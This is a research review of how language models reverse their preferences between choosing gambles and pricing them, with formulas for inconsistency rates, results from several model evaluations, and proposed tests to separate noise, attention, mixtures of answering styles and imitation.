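The May experiment used 28 pairs of P-bets and $-bets and eight dominance checks. A model that fails the dominance checks can't compare gambles reliably, so its other mismatches mean little.

A test for choice-price reversals should ask the model for a selling price, because expected utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) includes prompts for both pricing and choice, but its pricing prompt asks for a buying price. It gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble. The choice prompt asks the model to pick gamble A or gamble B. Both prompts also tell the model not to explain itself, which makes the answers easy to process but leaves no stated reasoning to compare them with.

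A tester should also avoid telling the model what to aim for. Some tests of rational choice in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) do state the model's objective, because they require the model to have a strict preference. But a reversal test that told the model to maximize expected value would measure its arithmetic and instruction-following instead of its preferences.

In *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make bookings, wording affected prices more than the direction of a preference. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, the amount that the small model Phi-4 Mini would implicitly pay for quality fell from $1,020 to $147, but the model still leaned toward quality. A wording change that moved both prices in a pair equally would not affect a reversal test, but one that moved the $-bet's price more could create or remove a reversal. The May experiment therefore used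 three formats: probabilities as decimals, probabilities as fractions in a bulleted list, and decimals again with the model as the owner of the gambles.

The language of the prompt can also change a model's choices. When eight models were given 18 dilemmas again in English translation, an option's share of answers moved by about 20 percentage points on average, and between two and six choices flipped, depending on the model (*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, 2026).

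The rules for unusable answers also belong in the preregistration. If a tester repeats the question whenever a model refuses or gives no number, the final data will contain only usable answers, and readers won't know how many attempts they took. The May experiment used no retries for malformed answers. It had no outright refusals and only nine unreadable answers. Calls to different companies were interleaved, so differences between days did not confound the comparison between models.

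### The inconsistency rate and its lower bound

Let p be the share of choice calls in which the model picks the P-bet, and q the probability that it prices the P-bet higher than the $-bet. No call contains both prices, so a tester can estimate q by comparing every price for the P-bet with every price for the $-bet. Ten prices for each give 100 comparisons. A tie counts as half a win for each gamble.

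A choice and a pair of prices can disagree in two ways. The model picks the P-bet and prices the $-bet higher, with probability p(1 − q), or it picks the $-bet and prices the P-bet higher, with probability (1 − p)q. Adding these gives the inconsistency rate:

inconsistency rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose a model picks the P-bet in eight calls out of ten, so p = 0.8. It prices the $-bet higher in 60% of the comparisons and the P-bet higher in 30%, and the other 10% are ties. Counting half the ties toward q gives q = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Of this, 0.52 is in the standard direction and 0.07 is in the nonstandard direction.

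The formula matches choices with prices at random, because separate calls provide no other way of matching them. Some of the disagreement might disappear if each choice could go with the prices that suit it best. Let a be the share of cases in which the model both picks the P-bet and prices it higher. The other P-bet choices, p − a, disagree with the prices. So do the other cases in which the P-bet has the higher price, q − a. The total disagreement is p + q − 2a. Since a can be no larger than the smaller of p and q, the total can never fall below the difference between them:

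lower bound = |p − q|

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, so at least 45% of the choices will conflict with the prices, no matter how the tester matches the answers.

O'Donoghue and colleagues count a preference as stable if p and q fall on the same side of one half, so a lower bound above zero does not prove that a preference is unstable. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 passes their test despite an inconsistency rate of 42% and a lower bound of 30%. The example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.35 fails because the two values fall on opposite sides of one half.

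The inconsistency rate itself shows which pairs fail. A little algebra turns the formula into

inconsistency rate = ½ − ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The product is negative only when p and q are on opposite sides of one half. A rate above 50% for a pair therefore means that the model leans toward one gamble when choosing and the other when pricing. If the rate is below 50%, the model leans toward the same gamble in both tasks, however large the lower bound.

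Testing an individual pair this way takes more than ten calls. If the model chooses the P-bet in eight calls out of ten, its true probability of choosing that bet could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the tester can't be sure that the model leans toward the P-bet. With 32 out of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%.

The test also assumes that errors are as likely to push an answer up as down. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, a single stable preference can produce any combination of p and q. Prices for a $-bet could easily have lopsided errors. Someone who thinks the 20% chance of $20 is worth $3 can underprice it by at most $3 but overprice it by as much as $17.

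### What the 25,920 calls found

The table gives the averages across the four models for the main format, which showed probabilities as decimals.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Picks the P-bet, prices the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Picks the $-bet, prices the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

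Most of the disagreement was in the standard direction, as in the human experiments. Standard reversals were four to five times as common as nonstandard ones. All four models became more consistent at their highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least, with DeepSeek and Gemini in between. The inconsistency rate was low on the dominance checks.

The difference may not be due to more reasoning, because a company's reasoning setting can change several things at once. One is the length of the visible answer, which averaged 47 tokens at the lowest settings and 452 at the highest. Length cannot explain the whole difference, because Gemini's visible answers became slightly shorter at its highest setting (48 tokens, down from 52).

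The lower bound fell much less than the inconsistency rate. The gap between them, which is the disagreement that comes from pairing variable answers at random, shrank from 14.2 percentage points at the lowest settings to 3.6 at the highest. On these figures, about 10.6 points of the 17.7-point drop in the inconsistency rate came from answers that varied less, and only 7.1 from choices and prices moving closer together. A user who turns up the reasoning setting may get steadier answers, but prices that match the choices only slightly better.

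That split is only approximate, because making only ten calls per question inflates the estimated lower bound. A model that chooses between the gambles with equal probability, and is equally likely to price either one higher, has a true lower bound of zero. But in ten choices its share of P-bets will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, so the estimated bound will average about 12% even if the tester knows q exactly. The inflation is greater when answers vary more, as they seem to have done at the lowest settings.

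The gap between the standard and nonstandard rates, which equals p − q, avoids this problem because its sampling errors tend to cancel over many pairs instead of accumulating. The gap was 29.4 points at the lowest settings and 20.1 at the highest, so small samples can't explain most of the mismatch.

### Other ways to get the same numbers

A high inconsistency rate in the standard direction does not prove that a model has a preference reversal. The table shows how four invented models would score on the $5/$20 pair. None of them both favors the P-bet in its choices and favors the $-bet in its prices.

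| Behavior | p | q | Standard direction | Nonstandard direction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the gamble listed first, and always prices the $-bet higher | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Chooses at random, and names random prices up to each gamble's prize | 0.5 | 0.125 | 44% | 6% | 38% |
| Prices both gambles at $4, and picks the likelier win when values tie | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
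| Favors the P-bet in both tasks, but prices less reliably | 0.9 | 0.6 | 36% | 6% | 30% |

The model with random prices comes close to the real averages at the lowest reasoning settings. It draws a price between $0 and $5 for the P-bet and between $0 and $20 for the $-bet, so the $-bet gets the higher price seven times out of eight. Loomes and Pogrebna trace a similar idea about people to a 1986 paper by MacCrimmon and Smith: those who are unsure what a $-bet is worth have more room to overstate its value than to understate it.

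The dominance checks make random pricing an unlikely explanation of the May results. A model that named prices at random would often have priced the worse gamble higher, but the tested models seldom contradicted themselves on those pairs.

Balancing the order does not rule out a habit of picking whichever gamble comes first, which *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* calls position lock. Swapping the order stops the habit from favoring either gamble, but it also makes a model with the habit appear evenly divided between them, so its inconsistency rate will be 50% whatever prices it gives. In the May experiment, display order was considered an unlikely cause because the test balanced it exactly. Separate results for each order would be better evidence. If a model picks the P-bet 80% of the time in both positions, position is not driving its choices.

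Ties are a more awkward problem. A risk-neutral model that prices both gambles at $4 and always picks the P-bet doesn't contradict itself, but the usual tie rule gives it an inconsistency rate of 50%. The May experiment treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, which is a sensible way to avoid counting rounding differences as preferences. But it also included pairs with nearly equal expected values, which a model that prices by expected value would often price as ties. Models may calculate expected values more often at high reasoning settings, so ties could account for part of the 25.4% there.

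Studies that use models to judge written answers have also had difficulty with near-ties. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points. When the model had to name a winner, its choice changed between runs on many questions where the scores were almost equal. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that the comparisons that contribute most to total inconsistency are often the least important for getting a ranking right. A report on gambles should therefore count ties separately and give results by the size of the gap in expected value. A mismatch could cost a user $2 in expected value if the gambles are worth $4 and $6, but only five cents if they are worth $4.00 and $4.05.

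Unreliable pricing is the hardest of the four to exclude using averages. An inconsistency rate of 30% could come from three pairs in ten that reverse every time, or from a model that favors the P-bet on every pair, with p = 1 and q = 0.7. Counting the pairs with rates reliably above 50% would distinguish these cases.

The May experiment is good evidence that these four models' choices and prices often conflict, and that they do so in the same direction as people's. It is much weaker evidence of how many of the 28 pairs a given model truly reverses.

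A low rate of reversals would not show that a model has one stable preference, either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether random noise around a single ranking can explain models' choices. Under that explanation, each option has a fixed score, and the model compares scores after adding independent noise to them. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must then pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models' choices violated this rule in nearly all of the paper's tests, including one on moral dilemmas, so a model's choices can be inconsistent even when no prices are involved.

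### How far the result extends

The May results come from a forum post, and the accompanying preprint was still unfinished. The author asked readers to criticize the method and listed better models of random error among the next steps. The preregistration makes the results more credible than those in an ordinary blog post, because it limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The results still need independent replication.

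The gambles also follow a format that has appeared in psychology papers for more than fifty years, so a model could have learned the reversal pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. Gambles in an unfamiliar form would help test that.

Using separate calls limits comparisons with people more than it limits conclusions about business tools, which may well produce rankings and prices in separate sessions. The author proposes a follow-up in which the model answers all three questions in one session, with task order balanced. O'Donoghue and colleagues likewise recommend collecting choices and valuations from the same person.

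Results may differ between a shared session and separate calls. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares questions asked singly, with memory, and jointly. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 14% of single trials, 20% of trials with memory and 44% of joint trials. When the gamble had the higher expected value, Kimi K2.5 took it in 94% of single trials but only 74% of trials with memory. A tester should treat a shared session as a separate condition, since it will not necessarily measure the same preference more accurately.

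### Prices against prices in newer models

A related experiment covers some newer models but uses neither gambles nor simple choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some calls, the model estimated the most that the person would pay for a single item. In others, it compared two items with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to find both offers equally good.

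The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model says that someone would pay up to $200 for a hotel room listed at $150, and up to $280 for another listed at $250. The first room costs $50 less than the person would pay and the second costs $30 less, so the second would need to be $20 cheaper to be as attractive as the first. If the model says that the second room could cost $40 more and still be as attractive, that answer implies the second room is the better deal, while the first pair of answers implies the first room is.

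Ford and colleagues made 15 calls for each of 300 questions, or 4,500 calls per model. They counted a reversal only when both estimates were clear enough to rule out indifference and pointed to different offers. This standard is stricter than the inconsistency rate, which includes every chance disagreement.

| Model | Reversals in 48 comparisons | Comparisons where the amounts differed reliably |
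|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 42 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1 | 20 |

The models' answers usually favored the same offer both times but differed on how much better it was. This may be harmless in a program that only needs to pick the better flight, but it would be a more serious problem in one that has to decide how much extra to pay. In the hotel examples, even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' answers by 19% to 45% of the listed prices, depending on the model.

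These low reversal counts don't show that newer models have overcome the problem found in May. GPT-5.5 was tested in both experiments, and it reversed only one of the 48 comparisons here. Both of Ford and colleagues' questions ask for an amount of money, while the May experiment compared an amount of money with a choice. The offers here also weren't designed to set a high probability against a large prize. Testing whether newer models still reverse their preferences between gambles would require giving them the gambles.

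Models that grade text offer a closer parallel to the May result. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which a model prefers the lower-scored of two responses when it compares them directly, even though the test swaps their order to remove position bias. These cases involve no money or probability, so conflicts between ratings and choices are not limited to gambles. Anyone who uses a model both to score options and to choose between them can run the same test on their own material, with scores in place of prices.

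## Finding what causes a model's reversals

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* offers several explanations for the May results but cannot separate them. Four are worth testing. The answers may vary at random around a single preference. The choice question may draw attention to probabilities and the pricing question to payoffs. The model may switch between several styles of answering, each consistent on its own. Or it may imitate people's reversals, either because it learned the pattern from human writing in general or because its training text includes accounts of the preference-reversal experiments.

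Any of these causes could lead a model to choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, so repeating the same test with more calls would do little to distinguish them. Asking for the choice and both prices in one session, or replacing the familiar gambles with unfamiliar ones, would help more. A tester could also offer each bet against a range of sure amounts, as Loomes and Pogrebna did with people, and compare the value implied by the model's choices with its stated price. The table shows the results expected from each cause.

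| Cause | Choice and prices in one session | Unfamiliar gambles | Choices against sure amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Reversals in both directions | Little change | Inferred values match typical prices |
| Attention to probability or payoff | Mostly standard reversals | Little change | $-bet priced above its inferred value |
| Mixture of styles | Few reversals | Little change | Same split over a wide range of sums |
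| Imitation of the published experiments | Mostly standard reversals | Few reversals | $-bet priced above its inferred value |

### Sampling noise

Random variation in a model's prices averages out over repeated calls. If the prices for a bet have a standard deviation of $3, the average of 15 calls has a standard error of about 77 cents, and the average of 500 calls has one of about 13 cents. If the gap between stated prices and inferred values stays the same size as calls accumulate, random variation is not the cause. Lopsided errors can still distort the average. A few prices of $15 would raise the average for the $-bet without moving the median, so a tester should report both.

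Ford and colleagues built their tests of flights, apartments and hotels on this principle. They treat each answer as the sum of the amount implied by the best-fitting set of values, a persistent error, and random variation, which is the only part that more calls to the model reduce.

In the hotel example from the previous section, separate prices made the second room the worse deal by $20. If the model's direct comparisons put the difference at $60 on average, that would be a mismatch, but both methods would still favor the first room. It would be a reversal only if the direct comparisons favored the second room and the margins of error on both estimates were small enough to rule out a difference of zero.

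Mismatches occurred in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, while reversals occurred in 2.1% to 12.5%. Chance alone would produce mismatches in about 5%. None of the six models gave answers that a single set of values could fully account for, although the remaining error was modest for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of listed prices.

A second test used only direct comparisons. If one offer is $10 better than a second, and the second is $25 better than a third, then a model comparing the first and third directly should say $35. These answers disagreed reliably in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases. For every model, they disagreed less often than the direct answers and separate prices that Ford and colleagues compared. Models are therefore somewhat inconsistent even when the form of the question stays the same, but changing the form seems to add to the inconsistency.

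These tests assume that a dollar matters equally at every price. That might reasonably be untrue for someone on a tight budget considering a hotel that charges $1,000 a night, so not every mismatch is a mistake. The models were also estimating what a described person would pay, not stating their own preferences. Still, the results are good evidence that averaging more answers will not make the answers to two forms of question agree. Ford and colleagues did not test choices between gambles, so their results do not show how much of the May result was noise.

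### Attention to probabilities or payoffs

Under the attention explanation, which psychologists developed for people, payoffs weigh more heavily when the answer is in dollars. This is easy to test on a model by asking for a probability instead of a price, for example the chance of winning $25 that would be as good as each bet. For the $5/$20 pair, a risk-neutral model should answer 16% for both bets, since 0.16 × $25 = $4. If the units of the answer direct attention, a model that gave the $-bet the higher price should now tend to give the P-bet the higher probability. People's valuations switched in this way when Shubatt and Yang changed the units. None of the model experiments described here included this test.

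There is some evidence that the wording of a prompt can change the weight a model gives to a feature. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and extras such as access to a hotel club. From the choices, they estimated how much weight a model put on each feature and on price. The ratio of a feature's weight to the price weight gives the model's implied willingness to pay for that feature. For instance, if club access offsets an extra HK$1,000 in price, the implied willingness to pay for it is HK$1,000.

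Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied that club access was worth HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 for guests in an earlier study. The prompt described the club at unusual length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues deleted that description, the implied value fell to HK$864.

They read this as a sign that longer descriptions get more weight. That may be right, but the deleted words also contained information, and a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not. A cleaner experiment would keep the facts the same and change only the number of words. With gambles, a tester could spell out the probability in a full sentence and give the prize as a bare number, then do the reverse. Any effect of length might change the size of a preference without reversing it, as in *PriceBench*.

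Inferring a value from choices can also give absurd results. When the prompt described the user as a business traveler whose company was paying, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, in rooms that cost at most HK$3,200. The figure was so high because the calculation divides by the weight the model gives to price, which was very small. The same thing could happen in a test that offers a choice between a bet and sure amounts of cash, so the amounts must extend far enough for the model to switch from the bet to the cash.

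*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* provides stronger evidence that the type of question matters. Nine chat models rated how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They also chose between sure amounts and even-chance gambles over the same sums. Eight of the nine models generally rated gains further from zero than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26.

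This tilt toward gains largely disappeared when the models made choices. Researchers measure loss aversion with a coefficient that is 1 when a loss counts as much as an equal gain, and higher when the loss counts for more. The models' choices gave coefficients from 0.88 to 1.59, while a standard estimate for people is 2.25. In the two models tested most fully, a formula built from a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than one built from the sums of money.

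The ratings also depended on what else was in the prompt. When sums were rated one at a time, the reported feelings were nearly as strong for small sums as for large ones. When the same two models rated all the outcomes together, the ratings became almost proportional to the money. Random variation would not produce such regular changes. But the experiment compared gains with losses, so it does not show that pricing in particular draws attention to payoffs.

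### A mixture of answering styles

A model might also give consistent answers within each call but switch between risk-averse and risk-seeking answers from call to call. Suppose it answers 60% of calls like the risk-averse person in the first section, who picks the P-bet and prices it at $3.20 and the $-bet at $0.80. It answers the other 40% like the risk-seeking person, who picks the $-bet and prices it at $8.94 and the P-bet at $4.47. The model then picks the P-bet 60% of the time. When the two prices come from separate calls, it also prices the P-bet higher 60% of the time, because the $-bet's price is either $0.80, which is below both P-bet prices, or $8.94, which is above both.

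The inconsistency rate is 48%, almost exactly what the May experiment found at the lowest reasoning settings, even though neither style produces reversals on its own. But the mixture produces 24% standard reversals and 24% nonstandard ones, while in May the standard kind was about four times as common. A fixed mixture like this one can therefore explain how often choices and prices disagree, but not why most of the reversals in May were standard.

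The mixture explanation predicts more standard reversals than nonstandard ones only if the pricing question brings out the risk-seeking style more often than the choice question does. If the model were risk-averse in 80% of choices but only 35% of pricing calls, it would produce 52% standard reversals and 7% nonstandard ones. The mixture explanation would then need something like the attention explanation to account for why the question changes the style.

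Having the model choose between the bet and various sure amounts would help to identify a mixture. The model in the example would take the $-bet over a sure $2 in 40% of calls, and over a sure $8 just as often, because both amounts lie between its two values for the bet. If it had a single value with ordinary noise, it would take the bet steadily less often as the sure amount rose. A mixture should also produce two clusters of prices, which would be hard to see in ten calls but fairly obvious in a hundred.

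Asking for the choice and prices in a single session is a limited test of the mixture explanation. If the model keeps to one style for a whole conversation, its choice and prices should agree, but they might also agree simply because the earlier answers are in its context. Frequent reversals within a session would therefore count strongly against the mixture explanation, while rare ones would support it only weakly. Linked answers still allow sharper tests than separate ones, as O'Donoghue and colleagues found with people.

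*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* provides the best evidence that a language model's choices can come from a mixture of rankings. Its statistical model assumes that the language model draws one of up to five rankings before each choice, then follows it with some random error. The researchers fitted this model to four-fifths of the pairs in each task and predicted choices on the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for moral dilemmas, but jokes required about three.

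Some of the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. When comparing the populations of 50 American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings but 41st in its most common one. The method also struggles to distinguish a mixture from errors that are correlated across questions. In simulations it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the fits that came close to five are doubtful. None of the tasks involved gambles or prices. Mixtures seem to be real in some models' choices, but nobody has shown that they cause reversals.

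### Imitation

A model that imitates people may have picked up a general human habit of pricing gambles by the prize, or it may recognize a published experiment and reproduce the reported result. Unfamiliar gambles can test for recognition, because reversals that depend on it should fade. They can't rule out a general habit, which would carry over to new gambles. A general habit is also compatible with the attention explanation, which is about how a model weighs a gamble while answering, whereas imitation is about where that way of weighing came from.

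In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B copy human preferences. They told the models that two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, were worth exactly the same. In one version, they added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance.

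When the sure amount was 10, equal to the lottery's value, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the currency people liked but not in the other one. When the sure amount was 5, copying people's taste meant giving up half the money, and the share who still did so fell to 17%.

In another version of the prompt, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, since 12 coins are worth more than 11 of equal value. The models still favored Tenits to a similar degree. GPT-4o's written answers all mistakenly concluded that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

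Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models descriptions of experiments on loss aversion. The models became more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse participants, and the size of the experiment (43 or 10,583 participants) made almost no difference. In a further test, GPT-4o saw the abstract of a real paper before deciding which lotteries to accept. Its loss-aversion coefficient was 1.79 after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion, 1.04 after one reporting hardly any, and 1.09 without an abstract.

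These results are striking, but they support only limited conclusions. The prompt with the abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they were partly following instructions when they copied the paper. In all the experiments, the human behavior was in the prompt. A model that copies what it has just read may not copy something from its training text when the prompt doesn't mention it. Both models are also old now.

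Evidence on recognition comes from a famous puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The one-half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected value, the one-quarter chance of $4 adds another $1, and so on without end, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people will pay only a small sum to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Of these, 26 gave a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, and the median was $10.

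The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models based their bids on expected value. Many of them had bid cautiously on the original game, so they were now offering more for the shorter one, even though it can never pay more.

Models would produce this contrast if they associated the original game with the well-known human answer and simply calculated when the game changed. But the contrast could also arise because the original game has no finite expected value to report, and the prompt required a specific number. The prompt's example answers of 10, 20 and 100 may have influenced the median, which was $10, or $20 at temperature zero. Classic P-bets and $-bets have finite expected values, so the same contrast might not appear with them.

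The feeling ratings are evidence against the simplest form of imitation, in which models copy published human results. People in the same rating task treat gains and losses about equally, but the models tilt toward gains. In an earlier run, the version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat-assistant training showed the same tilt, so the tendency may come from ordinary text rather than from published experiments.

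Unfamiliar gambles should keep the structure of the original pairs but change everything recognizable about them. The prizes might be hours of computing time, and the odds might come from drawing one of 37 numbered tiles. If a model passes dominance checks in the new format and the reversals disappear, the leading explanation is that it recognized the original gambles.

### Which explanations hold up

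The evidence best supports a broad version of the attention explanation, in which the form of the question changes how a model weighs the options. Two sets of experiments that did not use the classic gambles found persistent differences between question types. The narrower claim, that pricing draws attention to payoffs and choosing draws it to probabilities, fits the direction of the May reversals but has not been tested in models. The most direct test would be to ask for probabilities instead of prices.

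Noise around a single preference is the least likely of these causes to explain reversals completely, though it surely adds to the inconsistency rate. Lopsided noise in prices is harder to rule out, and testers should check for it with sure amounts before claiming a bias. A mixture of styles probably contributes in some models, but it can't explain the direction of the reversals on its own. Models are known to imitate human behavior when it is in the prompt. It is still unknown whether they reproduce the preference-reversal experiments from their training, but this would be fairly easy to test.

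The sure-amount test is a good first test because it uses separate calls and the original gambles. Testing five sums for each of two bets, with 40 calls per sum, takes 400 calls per pair. If the inferred value of the $-bet is well below its median price, neither symmetric noise nor a few extreme prices can fully explain the reversals. The tester can then change the units and the gambles to distinguish attention from recognition.

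A tester should also control response length, which on average rose with the reasoning setting in May. At each reasoning setting, the tester could ask for only a number in half the calls and a 200-word explanation in the other half. If reversals fall at the higher setting even when the answer is only a number, the visible explanation can't be responsible. This test would not identify the original cause, but it would help testers avoid mistaking a change in answer length for a change in preference.

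## Measuring a model's risk attitude by more than one method

Asking a model to choose between a gamble and each of a range of sure amounts can help diagnose a preference reversal. It is also a standard way to measure the model's attitude to risk, though testers use questionnaires, investment tasks and bids too. Studies using different methods have reached conclusions that seem incompatible. One found that each model has a stable risk profile, another that newer models are converging on risk neutrality, and a third that more advanced models have more humanlike preferences. Some of this conflict is real, but much of it arises because the studies define consistency differently.

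### The main instruments

With a list of sure amounts, the tester offers the model a choice between the gamble and each amount many times and records how often it takes the sure amount. A curve fitted to those percentages gives the certainty equivalent, the amount the model would take half the time. Suppose a gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model accepts 7 tokens instead in 10% of calls, 8 tokens in 50% and 9 tokens in 90%. Its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens, and its risk premium, the expected value it gives up to avoid the risk, is 2 tokens, or 20% of the gamble's expected value.

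The tester has to choose the range and spacing of the amounts, and whether to show the model all of them at once. Showing the whole list makes comparison easier but may influence the answer. In Shubatt and Yang's account of human pricing, answers drift toward the middle of the list. The method also assumes that a model takes the money more often as the amount rises. When it doesn't, there is no single switching point to report.

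Questionnaires are quicker, but their scores can fail to distinguish risk-neutral answers from risk-seeking ones. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six small models with a 13-item questionnaire from personal finance. One item offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option earns the highest score for risk-taking, but it also has the highest expected value, $5,000, so a model that simply chose the highest expected value would be scored as risk-seeking.

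All six models scored "average" on the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues then had the same models choose between randomly generated lotteries, and fitted standard utility functions to the choices. The best function varied by model, and its accuracy in predicting new choices ranged from 60% to 94%. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so a function with 60% accuracy describes a model's decisions poorly. Models with the same questionnaire result can therefore behave very differently when they choose between lotteries.

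Investment tasks have a similar ceiling. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, asked models how much of $10 they would put into a risky asset. The asset loses the whole investment with a probability of 67%, and otherwise wins 2.5 times the amount invested. The prompt doesn't make clear whether the winnings include the stake. If winners get their stake back on top of the winnings, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should invest all $10, as a risk-seeking one would. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should invest nothing.

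A tester can get a numerical bid in a single call, but the bid can depend heavily on how much money the model is told it has. In one version of the St. Petersburg game, Huang and colleagues told 28 models that they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half bid $100 a game, the most they could afford. Since the game has an infinite expected value, an expected-value maximizer would also bid the most it could afford, whatever its budget. Giving the models jobs with low, middle or high pay had less effect. Depending on the temperature setting, 22 to 24 of the models gave bids that did not rise steadily with income.

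Instead of stating the odds, a tester can show the model an outcome history, which is a record of past payoffs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave models histories of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from each option. These records can mislead, because a prize with a 10% chance on each draw will be missing from about one in eight 20-draw histories. The tester must decide in advance whether to base the right answer on the true odds or on the record.

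### A 50% chance of 20 tokens

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities based their tests of stability on one gamble. Models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers gave each model each of the eleven choices 50 times. They didn't state what the tokens were worth, so that models would rely less on what they had learned about people and money.

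Mikaelson and colleagues treat a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens, takes the sure amount when it is 11, and is indifferent at 10. If it takes the sure amount at 10, the share of choices in which it does so jumps from 0% to 100% between 9 and 10, and the fitted switching point is 9.5. If it gambled at 10 instead, the switching point would be 10.5.

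Differences within that range may therefore reflect how models break ties. The paper describes GPT-4.1 mini's score of 10.02 as risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral model that split its answers evenly at the tie would score 10.

The test covered fifteen OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6. The full-sized models moved steadily toward risk neutrality: GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Smaller models progressed less steadily (GPT-5.4 nano scored only 7.06), but every size of GPT-5.6 scored within half a token of 9.5.

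### Order, wording and presentation

A model with a real attitude to risk should make the same choices however the gamble is presented. Mikaelson and colleagues varied whether the sure amount came first or second, whether the eleven choices appeared together or separately, and the format of the answer. They also tried 37 versions of the prompt's wording and layout, and 31 versions of an added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday". The table shows how far each change moved the switching point, in tokens. The first column is the standard deviation across repeated answers to the same prompt, and the other columns are the largest differences between versions.

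| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewording | Added sentence | Order | Together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

These figures are spreads, so a higher number means a less stable model. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four by a wide margin, although the paper's text mistakenly calls it the most stable.

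Some of this model's shifts may be reasonable. Some of the added sentences say that the tokens "matter a great deal" or that a charity will receive a donation in proportion to them, and a sensible chooser might respond to either claim. But swapping the positions of the two options gives no reason to choose differently, and it still produces a shift of almost a full token. The zeros for the other models make them look slightly more consistent than they are, because the figures for rewording and added sentences exclude the most extreme fifth of the versions.

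Older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together, and when it asked them to reason before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount. The effect of prompted reasoning is known only for the OpenAI series, with built-in reasoning turned off. Mikaelson and colleagues could not repeat that comparison on the four models in the table because users cannot turn reasoning off in some of them.

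### Stakes, beneficiaries and realistic settings

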